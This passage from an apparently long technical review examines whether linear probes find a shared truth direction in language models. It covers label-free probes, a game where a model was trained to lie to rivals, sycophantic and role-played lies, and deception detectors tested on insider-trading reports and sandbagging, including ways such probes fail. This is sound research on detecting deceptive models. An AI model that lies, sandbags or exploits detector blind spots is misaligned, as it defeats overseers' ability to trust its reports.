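where *p*(yes) and *p*(no) are the probabilities that the probe gives to the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question. The first term is zero when they add up to 1, and the second when one of them is 0. Now take a feature that has nothing to do with the answer, such as whether the question mentions an animal. For "Are cats mammals?", set *p*(yes) to 1 and *p*(no) to 0. For "Is Paris in France?", set *p*(yes) to 0 and *p*(no) to 1. Both terms are zero for both questions, so the probe is optimal. It would answer "yes" to every question about animals and "no" to everything else.

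This proves only that such probes exist. It doesn't show that training would find them, or even that a linear probe could express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, several of them on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The label-free methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, while many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review.

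In a third experiment, the prompt included example answers in which Alice always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes trained with Burns and colleagues' method then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. Two other label-free methods still mostly gave the right answers.

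Farquhar and colleagues leave open whether the probes in the second experiment found Alice's opinion or just whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the prompt. Either way, the information about the reviews had not disappeared, since ordinary probes trained with labels worked well in all of the experiments, including those where label-free probes did no better than guessing.

Levinstein and Herrmann found something similar without deliberately adding a distraction. When they applied Burns and colleagues' method to sentences and their negations, the probes usually satisfied the consistency requirement by detecting the word "not". At the last layer, one probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated sentences 0.04, although about half of the sentences in each group were true.

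### Truth and the prescribed answer

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a case in which the property that coincides with truth is known exactly. A language model plays a game in which the prompt states a secret bit (0 or 1) and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the letters and their meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising which letter the model is about to give.

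| Secret bit | User | Truth | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ally | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Ally | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Rival | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose we train a truth probe only on the ally trials, where the model is supposed to be honest. A colleague who wanted a probe for the prescribed answer would use the same activations and labels, and would get the same probe. Testing it on more ally trials can't reveal whether it tracks truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

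On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so a probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must sum to one. For any pair of rival trials, one with bit 1 and one with bit 0, scoring the first higher counts towards the truth AUROC and scoring the second higher counts towards the prescribed-answer AUROC (a tie counts as half for each). A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.1 is therefore also a prescribed-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.9. This holds for any model, and Jayabahu measured it only to check his code.

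In the main experiment, Gemma-2-9B was trained by reinforcement learning to give true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. In all three training runs, the model ended up lying on every rival trial. Probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. Probes trained on a mixture of ally and rival trials, and tested on the same activations, scored 1.000 in all three runs. The ally-trained probes' failure therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

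The game closely matches the example with *s* and *c*. If *p* is +1 for allies and −1 for rivals, then τ·*p* is the prescribed answer, so *c* carries the prescribed answer and *s* carries the truth. As in the example, the mixed probe is not the ally probe with its sign reversed, since a reversed ally probe would rank the ally trials backwards. In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.53 to 0.59. The example's cosine of 0.55 is similar only by coincidence, because its length of 1.5 was arbitrary.

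Aliasing doesn't always lead to inversion. A Llama model and a Mistral model learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. Their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials, even though the truth and the prescribed answer were just as indistinguishable during training. The training labels don't determine which of the two a probe tracks, and the result depends on the model.

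#### Frozen and refitted probes

Jayabahu also found a problem with comparing probes across contexts. He gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different instructions for dealing with rivals, without changing the model. He trained one probe on ally trials under a reference instruction and applied it without retraining to the other 14. He also trained a separate probe for each of those 14, again on ally trials.

The refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation of truth. But the frozen probe never fell below 0.875. Under one instruction, both probes correctly classified every held-out ally trial, where the model answered honestly. On the same rival trials, the frozen probe scored 0.986, so truth was still easy to read in the activations, but the refitted probe scored 0.080 because it got true and false mostly backwards.

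Freezing a probe isn't always better than refitting it. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on prompts that stated the bit to prompts where the model had to work it out, AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. It is sensible to report both frozen and refitted results.

#### Limits of the game

The mixed probes had the advantage of seeing labelled rival trials and about twice as many training examples, roughly 700 instead of 350. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers of examples, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The main finding, that the truth was still readable, holds despite the extra data.

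The more serious limit is that the prompt states the secret. The mixed probe could read the bit perfectly by layer 4, so it may be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything the model has judged to be true. Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model had to infer the bit. For example, the prompt might state that queue P holds 74 items, that queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. In Gemma, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is hard to explain by copying. An ally-trained probe fell to 0.374. But the model lied to rivals only about half the time in that run, and Jayabahu's three attempts to train a reliable liar on this version all failed. The contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 therefore comes only from the game with a stated secret.

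Pushing the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model along the mixed direction also had little effect on its behaviour, making at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Jayabahu claims only that the truth remains readable. He does not claim that the model believes or uses it, or that aliasing caused the failures other researchers have reported.

There is related evidence from less artificial settings. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing lie-detection probes on 8,916 answers from three models that were playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. We would expect this if the probes had partly learned to recognise the kind of prompt that usually leads to false answers. Von Klinski and colleagues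 recommend training data in which truth doesn't vary with other concepts.

### When failure is strong evidence

A failed probe is evidence against a shared variable only to the extent that the probe would have succeeded if there were one. Suppose, for illustration, that a probe has a 95% chance of failing if the model has no shared truth variable. If the model does have one, a naive probe, trained in a single context, might still have a 70% chance of failing, while a well-controlled probe might have only a 20% chance.

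| Probe (invented figures) | Chance of failure without a shared variable | Chance of failure with one | Ratio | Probability of no shared variable after a failure, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.95 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Well-controlled | 0.95 | 0.2 | 4.75 | 83% |

The well-controlled probe's failure should change our minds a good deal, and the naive probe's hardly at all. On the same figures, a success by the well-controlled probe would favour a shared variable by 16 to 1 (0.8 against 0.05), so the experiment is worth running whichever result we expect.

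The more careful version of the argument relies on repeated failure. If five naive probes failed independently, their ratios would multiply to about 4.6, nearly as much as the ratio for one failure of a well-controlled probe. But the failures aren't independent if all five probes have the same flaw. If each was trained in a single context, whatever caused the first to fail probably caused the others to fail too, and the fifth failure adds very little evidence.

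For a transfer failure to count as well controlled, the training data should include, in reasonable proportions, contexts where truth differs from the most obvious other properties a probe could detect instead. The model itself should be able to judge the test statements correctly. A probe trained on the test domain should succeed there, since otherwise that layer may contain nothing for a probe to read. The probe should also target what the model takes to be true, rather than whether its answer is correct.

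Few of the failures so far meet all of these conditions. Levinstein and Herrmann's second set of probes was trained on very few negated sentences. Azizian and colleagues used much more varied training data, and specialised probes worked on their test tasks, so their experiment comes closer. But they tested answer probes, which have to detect the model's own mistakes rather than what it believes. Those probes could have failed to transfer even if the model had a single variable for everything it takes to be true.

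## Can better isolation recover one truth direction?

If failed probes mixed a shared truth signal with local features, then making the local features cancel out should repair them. Several teams have tried this in different ways. Transfer usually improves, sometimes dramatically, but it is less clear what the repaired probes detect.

### Adding opposites to the training data

Marks and Tegmark thought that the close association between words such as "Paris" and "France" could explain the negation failures. City statements that pair associated words tend to be true when plain but false when negated, as in "Paris is not in France." If the training data includes both kinds, association gives the wrong answer half the time, so the probe has to rely on truth.

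They tested this on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on city statements with and without the negated versions, and on number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" with and without "smaller than" statements. In both cases, adding the opposites raised average accuracy on other datasets. For the cities, most of the gain was on negated translations such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", so the probe may only have learned to handle the word "not". The number comparisons are better evidence, since they contain no "not" and don't resemble the test sentences. In the two larger models, probes trained only on both kinds of number comparison classified more than 95% of plain Spanish translations correctly.

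These probes might still have been detecting likely text rather than truth. To check, Marks and Tegmark collected nonfactual text that ended in either the token a model ranked as most likely or the one it ranked 100th, and trained probes to tell the two apart. These likelihood probes did well on plain translations, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance on some datasets where the two conflict. After the negated opening "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. The truth probes must therefore have used something besides likelihood. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that it could still be something closely related to truth, such as whether a statement is commonly believed.

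They also tested whether the model uses these directions. A prompt gave two Spanish translations labelled true or false, followed by a third for the model to label. Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations at the end of the third statement along a probe's direction, far enough to turn an average false statement into an average true one by the probe's measure, or the reverse. An effect of 0 means that the model's labels didn't change. An effect of 1 means that it labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labelled true ones, or the reverse. For directions found by subtracting averages in the 13B model, the effects were:

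| Training data for the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| City statements | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| City statements and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The direction found using statements about cities and their negations almost completely controlled how the model labelled translations, even though no translations were used to find it. This is some of the best evidence that a direction found in one domain affects the model's outputs in another.

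The last two rows, however, show that better isolation, as measured by a probe's accuracy, doesn't always find a direction with more influence on the model. Adding "smaller than" statements made the probe more accurate on translations but made its direction much less effective at changing the model's labels. This didn't happen in the 70B model. The direction from likely and unlikely text had a substantial effect on the labels, even though it predicted truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark could not explain either result.

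### Truth and polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the idea of two features into a geometric model. A statement's *polarity* is whether it is affirmative or negated. In their model, truth shifts an activation along two directions. The shift along the *general* direction has the same sign for both polarities, while the shift along the *polarity-sensitive* direction reverses for negated statements. These directions are the *s* and *c* of the earlier example with two contexts, so averaging over affirmative and negated statements leaves only the general direction.

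Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on this idea. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, set out a version of it in steps:

1. Subtract the average activation from every activation.
2. Use least squares to find a direction that predicts whether a statement is true (+1) or false (−1).
3. Use logistic regression to find a direction that predicts whether the statement is affirmative or negated.
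4. Measure how far each activation lies along the two directions, and combine these two numbers in a weighted sum.

The direction in step 3 marks whether a sentence contains "not", which is different from the polarity-sensitive truth direction. Adding a number that depends only on whether a sentence is negated can move the cut-off between true and false for negated sentences, but can't reverse their ranking. The general direction therefore has to provide most of the separation between true and false sentences.

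The classifier was right 94% of the time on simple statements. Bürger and colleagues also gave it a harder test, using 52 scenarios in which the language model itself told lies after some preceding conversation. In a summary of the work, they reported 95% accuracy on this test (their conference slides give 93.8%), compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression and 73% for Burns and colleagues' label-free method. These scenarios were very different from the classifier's training data, which contained only simple affirmative and negated statements about a limited range of topics. They also found the same two-dimensional structure in models from the Gemma, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 families.

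In the discussion of *Truth is Universal*, one reader asked whether the general direction was a basic feature of the model or a combination of several features, some of which might reverse on, say, French text. The reply was that it could be a combination, since nobody can test every possible change of context. Averaging over polarity removes the part that reverses with polarity, but not a part that reverses with something that never varied in the training data.

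#### The balance changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer, layer 12. Poulis and colleagues fitted the two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how much of the truth-related variation each one explained. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 of it and the general direction only about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one, whose share was falling. Poulis and colleagues concluded that the two-dimensional picture probably describes a stage of the model's processing rather than a universal fact about truth directions.

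A short calculation shows how much the choice of layer could matter. Suppose that each share is proportional to the squared length of its component, with *G* the general share and *P* the polarity-sensitive one. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements then have a cosine of

(*G* − *P*) / (*G* + *P*)

This gives about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12, and it approaches 1 as the polarity-sensitive part fades. A researcher could therefore report that affirmative and negated statements have nearly opposite truth directions, unrelated ones or the same one, depending on which layer of the model they probed. Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence in plots of another model, LLaMA-2-13B. The direction separating true from false city statements and the direction doing so for their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally the same.

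This strengthens the case for a shared variable because it suggests that the model itself partly separates truth from polarity. A probe applied at a late enough layer has much less polarity to remove. But the evidence is strongest for simple facts. Poulis and colleagues' probes for counting and arithmetic settled on a stable direction across layers much less clearly than their probes for recalling facts. Even at layer 12, the two directions together explained only about two-thirds of the variation related to truth.

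Transfer also improved when Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and retrained the probes. Probes trained on any of the three arithmetic tasks then transferred almost perfectly to plain, negated and combined facts about cities. Without the question, the probe for two-step sums had transferred only weakly to these statements. This may be because a model has little need to compute whether a sum is correct unless it is asked.

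### Training on dozens of datasets

Pairing statements with their opposites works when researchers know which feature is interfering with the probe. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tried to remove the need for this knowledge by training a probe on many different datasets. With enough of them, features that help on some datasets and mislead on others should mostly cancel out.

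A logistic regression probe trained on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, was right 82% of the time on that benchmark but only 54% of the time on eight other datasets. The drop of about 25 points that later researchers often cite from this work comes from TruthfulQA alone, which is an unusual benchmark, but they cite it as if it applied to single-dataset probes in general.

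Liu and colleagues then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on eight datasets covering three other kinds: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. As in Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, the language model read answers that the researchers supplied rather than writing its own. The table compares the pooled probe, trained by subtracting averages, with the better of two simple alternatives, which were asking the model whether the answer was correct and using the probability the model assigned to the answer.

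| Model | Pooled probe | Better alternative |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7b-chat | 70% | 65% |
| LLaMA2-13b-chat | 74% | 73% |
| Mistral-7b | 77% | 64% |

Accuracy rose as Liu and colleagues added more kinds of task, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. We would expect this if narrow probes fail mainly because they pick up features specific to their training tasks, which more examples of the same kind don't help to rule out.

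The signal shared across tasks was also only part of the signal a probe could use. In LLaMA2-7b-chat, a logistic regression probe reached 69% accuracy on the held-out tasks, compared with 79% when its training data included examples from the test datasets. Guessing would give 50%, so the held-out probe's gain over guessing was about two-thirds as large as the other probe's. The earlier example with seven tasks showed the same pattern.

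Two details make the result harder to interpret. First, the probe read the combined outputs of several attention heads, the small units that move information between tokens. Liu and colleagues tested all 1,024 heads and kept the best one or two for each training dataset, so a single formula could be adding up several local truth signals stored in different places. Second, "correct" had a different meaning in each kind of task. A correct summary is faithful to an article, and a correct sentence completion is a sensible way for a story to continue. The property they share with a correct trivia answer might be closer to plausibility than to truth.

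### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues proposed that both sides are partly right. Under their *truthfulness spectrum hypothesis*, a model has some directions that mark truth in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these, so it may transfer well even if the model has domain-specific directions, or poorly even if it has a general one.

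To test this, they assembled true and false statements of five kinds:

| Kind of truth | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong. |

They added two kinds of lying. For *sycophantic* lying, they asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with a short biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. For comparison, they used the same question and biography but had the expert favour the model's original answer. The model agreed with the expert in both cases, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting agreement.

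For *expectation-inverted* lying, Ying and colleagues instructed the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then added a true or false statement. Because a true statement goes against this instruction, they labelled the true statements as lies and the false ones as honest.

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the others. A probe trained on definitional statements, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. But transfer to the two kinds of lying was close to chance, at about 0.55. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones. A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well in each domain as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues concluded that general directions exist and that training on one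 domain had failed to find them.

The pooled test was easier than Liu and colleagues' test because the probe was trained on examples from every domain it was tested on. The result shows that one direction can fit all of these domains, but it doesn't show that the direction would work on a new kind of lie. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a detector trained on very varied data.

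The labels also limit what the pooled direction could represent. To do well everywhere, it has to score "Paris is in France" as honest in an ordinary conversation and as a lie after the instruction to be dishonest. A direction that tracked only whether statements are true couldn't do this, so the pooled direction must respond at least partly to whether a statement fits what the prompt calls for, much like the prescribed answer in Jayabahu's game.

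### Why ordinary cosines can mislead

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, another benchmark of correct and incorrect answers, while probes trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99. Some of the TruthfulQA probes' scores were well below 0.5, which is puzzling because the directions for the two benchmarks were nearly at right angles, with an absolute cosine of only 0.08. That seems to make the probes unrelated, and unrelated probes should score around 0.5.

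The explanation may be that activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. A probe can have large weights on directions that barely vary, and these weights affect its cosine with other probes but not its scores. In Ying and colleagues' data, nearly all the variation lay in fewer than 100 dimensions out of 8,192. They therefore used a cosine that takes the variation into account:

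cos_Σ(*w*₁, *w*₂) = *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / (√(*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁) √(*w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is −0.92, so they point in nearly opposite directions. If the two dimensions are uncorrelated and the activations have a variance of 100 in the first and 0.01 in the second, the weighted cosine is 0.995. The two probes would rank statements almost identically, because the second dimension contributes almost nothing to either probe's score.

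Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This weakens the geometric argument for separate truth directions, because the low ordinary cosines that Azizian and colleagues found between tasks are compatible with good transfer.

The 98% is less surprising than it looks because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe trained on the test domain is almost perfect, any other probe with closely matching scores must also do well. The weighted cosine is therefore a good measure of how similar two probes are, but it doesn't explain why. It also can't predict transfer to an unlabeled domain, because calculating it requires a probe trained there.

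### Removing directions one at a time

If a model has both general and specific truth directions, it should be possible to separate them. Ying and colleagues did this by repeatedly finding a direction and deleting it:

1. Train a probe on all the domains together.
2. Remove its direction from every activation, so that no later probe can use it.
3. Train a new pooled probe on what remains, and repeat.
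4. Do the same for groups of domains that still share a direction.
5. Finally, train a probe on each domain separately.

The first general direction was 85% to 100% accurate in every domain, and the next four also worked well in all of them. The directions left at the end were mostly accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere. This is good evidence that domain-specific directions exist, which ordinary probing on one domain would not have revealed.

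It also complicates the search for a single truth direction, since there were five general ones at right angles to each other. They might be five separate signals or five imperfect readings of one. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that explains how one signal could produce all five. If true and false statements have the same average activation, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, at least by the usual measures of error that probes minimise in training. In principle, deleting the direction between the two averages is enough to reduce linear probes to that level on any one dataset. Logistic regression generally finds a somewhat different direction, so deleting that one leaves some of the signal for the next probe to find. The number of deletions therefore doesn't tell us how many truth variables a model has.

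In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues erased everything a linear probe could use to separate true from false statements in one of the five domains, then trained new probes on the altered activations. Probes trained on the other domains were still almost perfect on their own domain. They still transferred to some domains but failed on others, and which ones they failed on depended on the domain erased. If all transfer depended on one shared direction, erasing it should have damaged transfer everywhere.

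Ying and colleagues then looked for the simplest pattern of sharing that would reproduce these results. The best fit gave most of the weight to directions shared by three to six domains, rather than to a direction shared by all domains or to directions specific to one. The exact pattern depends on their assumptions, including that the contributions of different shared directions to AUROC add up. But the uneven failures were observed independently of this model, and they suggest directions shared by different groups of domains more than a single direction with domain-specific additions.

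### What training and steering reveal

The shared part of the signal can also change during training. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. In the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 and 0.59. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

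Ying and colleagues suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison can't establish that, because training changes many things about a model at once, but it does show that a probe's failure on a chat model needn't reflect how the base model represented truth. Even in the base models, 0.74 is far from reliable.

In the steering experiment mentioned earlier, Ying and colleagues added directions to the activations of Llama-8B at layer 15 while it answered 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the log probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The average effects were small. Specific directions widened the gap in favour of the correct answer by 0.05, and the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Relative to the wrong answer, the correct answer became about 5% more probable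 with specific directions and about 7% less probable with the general one.

The general direction raised the probability of both answers, but raised the wrong answer's probability more. The specific directions that worked did so mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. One explanation is that the general direction is a sum of specific ones and that only the specific ones affect the model's answers. This would fit Azizian and colleagues' finding that adding up seven specialised probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks.

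But the test favored many of the specific directions, because its questions were all factual and those directions came from factual datasets, while the general direction also had to fit sycophantic lies. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, so a general direction trained without sycophancy might have done better. Marks and Tegmark found much larger effects, but they asked the model to label statements as true or false, which is closer to what their probes had learned.

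### Restricting what the probe can use

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) kept the training set narrow and restricted which parts of the activation the probe could use. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's honest and deceptive answers in short role-playing scenarios, then tested the probes on three other datasets: reports by a model acting as a trader that had used inside information, the same model's answers when asked directly about the insider trading, and *sandbagging*, which is deliberately doing badly on a task.

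They first broke the role-playing activations down into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and kept the first 100. Starting with none of these, they repeatedly added whichever component most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the test dataset, and stopped when no addition improved it by more than 0.001. The probe's weights always came from the role-playing data, and the final score came from test examples not used in the search. On average, the search chose between 8 and 15 components.

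| Test dataset | Whole activation | Components chosen without test labels | Components chosen with test labels | Probe trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

With the right components, a probe trained only on role-playing did almost as well on insider trading reports as one trained on the reports themselves. The third dataset was less informative, because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on it.

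The search used labels from the test dataset, so this result is weaker evidence for a shared signal than it looks. Among 100 components, some will point the same way in both datasets by chance, even if the two kinds of deception have nothing in common. A search guided by test labels can pick these out, and they will keep working on new examples from the same dataset. When the searches used all the labelled test examples, no component was chosen for all three datasets, and the two insider trading datasets shared none, which gives some reason to worry that this happened here.

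Choosing components without test labels is therefore a fairer test. Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the role-playing examples that scored highest and lowest on each component. The model described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component was rated above 6, and they kept the 19 that received a 6 in both of two separate runs. Keeping these components achieved 78% of the label-guided search's improvement on insider trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging.

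Choosing the components that mattered most to the original probe didn't help at all, so the probe had been relying on the wrong ones. The judge described one highly rated component as contrasting denial or deflection with giving details, and another as picking up hedged, defensive wording. Both could help detect deception in many settings, but how evasive or detailed an answer is doesn't reliably show whether it is honest. A probe built from such components could transfer well by recognising how deceptive answers tend to sound, without detecting whether the model believes them.

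## If one probe works everywhere, has it found one belief?

A probe trained on pooled datasets can succeed even if the model has no shared truth variable, because the probe might be adding up many separate truth signals or detecting something that usually accompanies truth. A probe can also fail to transfer when the model does have a shared truth variable.

### Adding up separate truth signals

Imagine a model with a completely separate truth signal for each of five domains. A statement in domain *k* has the activation

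*a* = τ·*u*ₖ + noise

As before, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The five vectors *u*₁ to *u*₅ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 in every dimension. A probe trained on domain 1 has the direction *u*₁. It is almost perfect in domain 1, but its score in domain 2 is pure noise because *u*₁·*u*₂ = 0. The same is true of every other pair of domains.

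Now pool equal numbers of examples from all five domains and subtract the average false activation from the average true one. The result points along the sum *w* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃ + *u*₄ + *u*₅. For a statement in domain 2, four of the five products are zero and the fifth is 1, so

*w*·*a* = τ + noise

The noise now comes from five directions, which raises its standard deviation to 0.25 × √5, or about 0.56. On average, a random true statement scores 2 points higher than a random false one, and the standard deviation of this gap is 0.56 × √2, or about 0.79. If the noise is normally distributed, the true statement scores higher 99.4% of the time, so the pooled probe has an AUROC of 0.994 in every domain, even though no two domains share a truth signal.

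Each extra domain adds noise to the sum:

| Number of domains | AUROC of the sum in each domain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.994 |
| 20 | 0.897 |
| 100 | 0.714 |

A direction that all the domains shared would not lose accuracy in this way. But with only five or ten domains, a sum can be just as accurate.

Any five perpendicular vectors of length 1 each have a component of 1/√5, or about 0.45, along their sum, whatever they encode. The five signals therefore have this component too, but it doesn't show that they encode anything in common. A sixth domain's signal, if perpendicular to the other five, would have no component along that sum.

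Ying and colleagues accept that their general directions may be "superpositions of domain-specific ones". The five-domain example doesn't fit all of their results, because probes trained on one kind of truth worked on the others, which wouldn't happen if the signals were perpendicular. It fits their results on sycophantic lying better, because probes transferred to it at close to chance until the training data included examples of it.

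Azizian and colleagues took the success of their summed probes as a sign of separate signals, but directions that partly overlap also reinforce one another when added. If we find directions by subtracting averages, and each task supplies the same number of true and false examples, the direction found from the pooled data is proportional to the sum of the separate ones, whether or not the tasks share anything.

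### Leaving a domain out

If we leave domain 5 out of the training data, the sum becomes *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃ + *u*₄. Its score in domain 5 is noise, so its AUROC there is 0.5, and adding other domains to the training data wouldn't raise it. A probe that used a shared component would beat chance in domain 5. We can therefore distinguish a shared signal from a sum of separate ones by testing on a held-out domain, but not by testing on the training domains.

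Several of the results so far are tests of this kind:

| Source | Training data | New domain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements | Spanish translations | Over 95% correct in the two larger models |
| Bürger and colleagues | Simple statements and their negations | The model's own lies in 52 scenarios | About 95% correct |
| Liu and colleagues | 14 kinds of task | Three other kinds | 70–77% correct |
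| Azizian and colleagues | Six tasks | A seventh | Accepted 52% of correct answers and 34% of wrong ones |
| Ying and colleagues | Four kinds of truth | Sycophantic lying | AUROC of 0.62 in the chat version of Llama-70B, 0.74 in the base version |

All of these probes beat chance, so completely separate signals can't fully explain the results. In LLaMA2-7b-chat, Liu and colleagues' pooled probe beat chance on all eight held-out datasets, with accuracies from 59% to 83%. The pooled probe that detected sycophantic lying well had been trained on examples of it, so that result doesn't show that the probe generalizes.

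Even a pass doesn't show that every domain shares one direction. Take five new perpendicular vectors, *v*₁ to *v*₅, and arrange the domains in a ring so that each shares one vector with each of its two neighbours:

| Domain | Truth signal |
|---|---|
| 1 | *v*₁ + *v*₂ |
| 2 | *v*₂ + *v*₃ |
| 3 | *v*₃ + *v*₄ |
| 4 | *v*₄ + *v*₅ |
| 5 | *v*₅ + *v*₁ |

No vector appears in more than two domains. With the same noise as before, a probe trained on domain 1 is almost perfect in domains 2 and 5 but at chance in domains 3 and 4. A probe trained on domains 2 to 5, however, has an AUROC of 0.999 in domain 1, because *v*₂ also appears in domain 2 and *v*₁ in domain 5. By symmetry, a probe trained on any four domains does equally well on the fifth.

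Real models may be somewhat like this, since Ying and colleagues' erasure experiments pointed to directions shared among three to six domains. A stricter test would also leave the tested domain's neighbours out of the training data. In the ring, a probe trained only on domains 3 and 4 falls to 0.5 in domain 1. But researchers don't know in advance which domains are neighbours.

Tests of a probe also have to vary more than the subject matter. *Rift* (2026) tested probes on lies about geography, science and history, using the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A probe trained on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the other two. But the lies and the honest answers came from different prompt templates, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. It recommends training on one format of deception and testing on another.

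### Features that make almost anything readable

A probe could also succeed by computing something that the model hasn't computed. Even a linear probe can do this, because a weighted sum of enough varied features can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that the model doesn't need to have learned these features. In a simulation, they converted pairs of numbers into 256 random waves and passed the waves through a small, untrained network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover the original numbers almost perfectly.

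An untrained language model's random weights contain no information about where Lima is, so a truth probe couldn't use them to classify statements about cities missing from the probe's training data. But suppose a trained model's activations encode the country Lima is in, the country the sentence mentions, and many non-linear mixtures of the two. A probe might combine the mixtures to detect whether the countries match, even if the model never compared them.

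Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further measurements. So far they have applied them to simulations and vision models, but not to language models.

**Reverse predictivity** measures how much of the variation in a network's activations can be predicted from a factor, whereas a probe predicts the factor from the activations. At a width of 1,024, linear probes recovered the pairs of numbers almost perfectly from both trained and random networks. But the numbers explained 99% of the variation in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, 78% in those trained without it, and only about 20% in the random networks.

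For truth, the factor would be the label "true" or "false". In the example with five separate signals, this label explains only a fifth of the variation related to truth. If the domains shared one direction, it would explain all of that variation. Real activations also vary with subject and wording, so the label would probably explain a small share of the total variation in either case. Researchers would need to compare that share with the largest share any single factor could explain. Poulis and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they compared the general and polarity-sensitive directions, but they covered only plain and negated statements.

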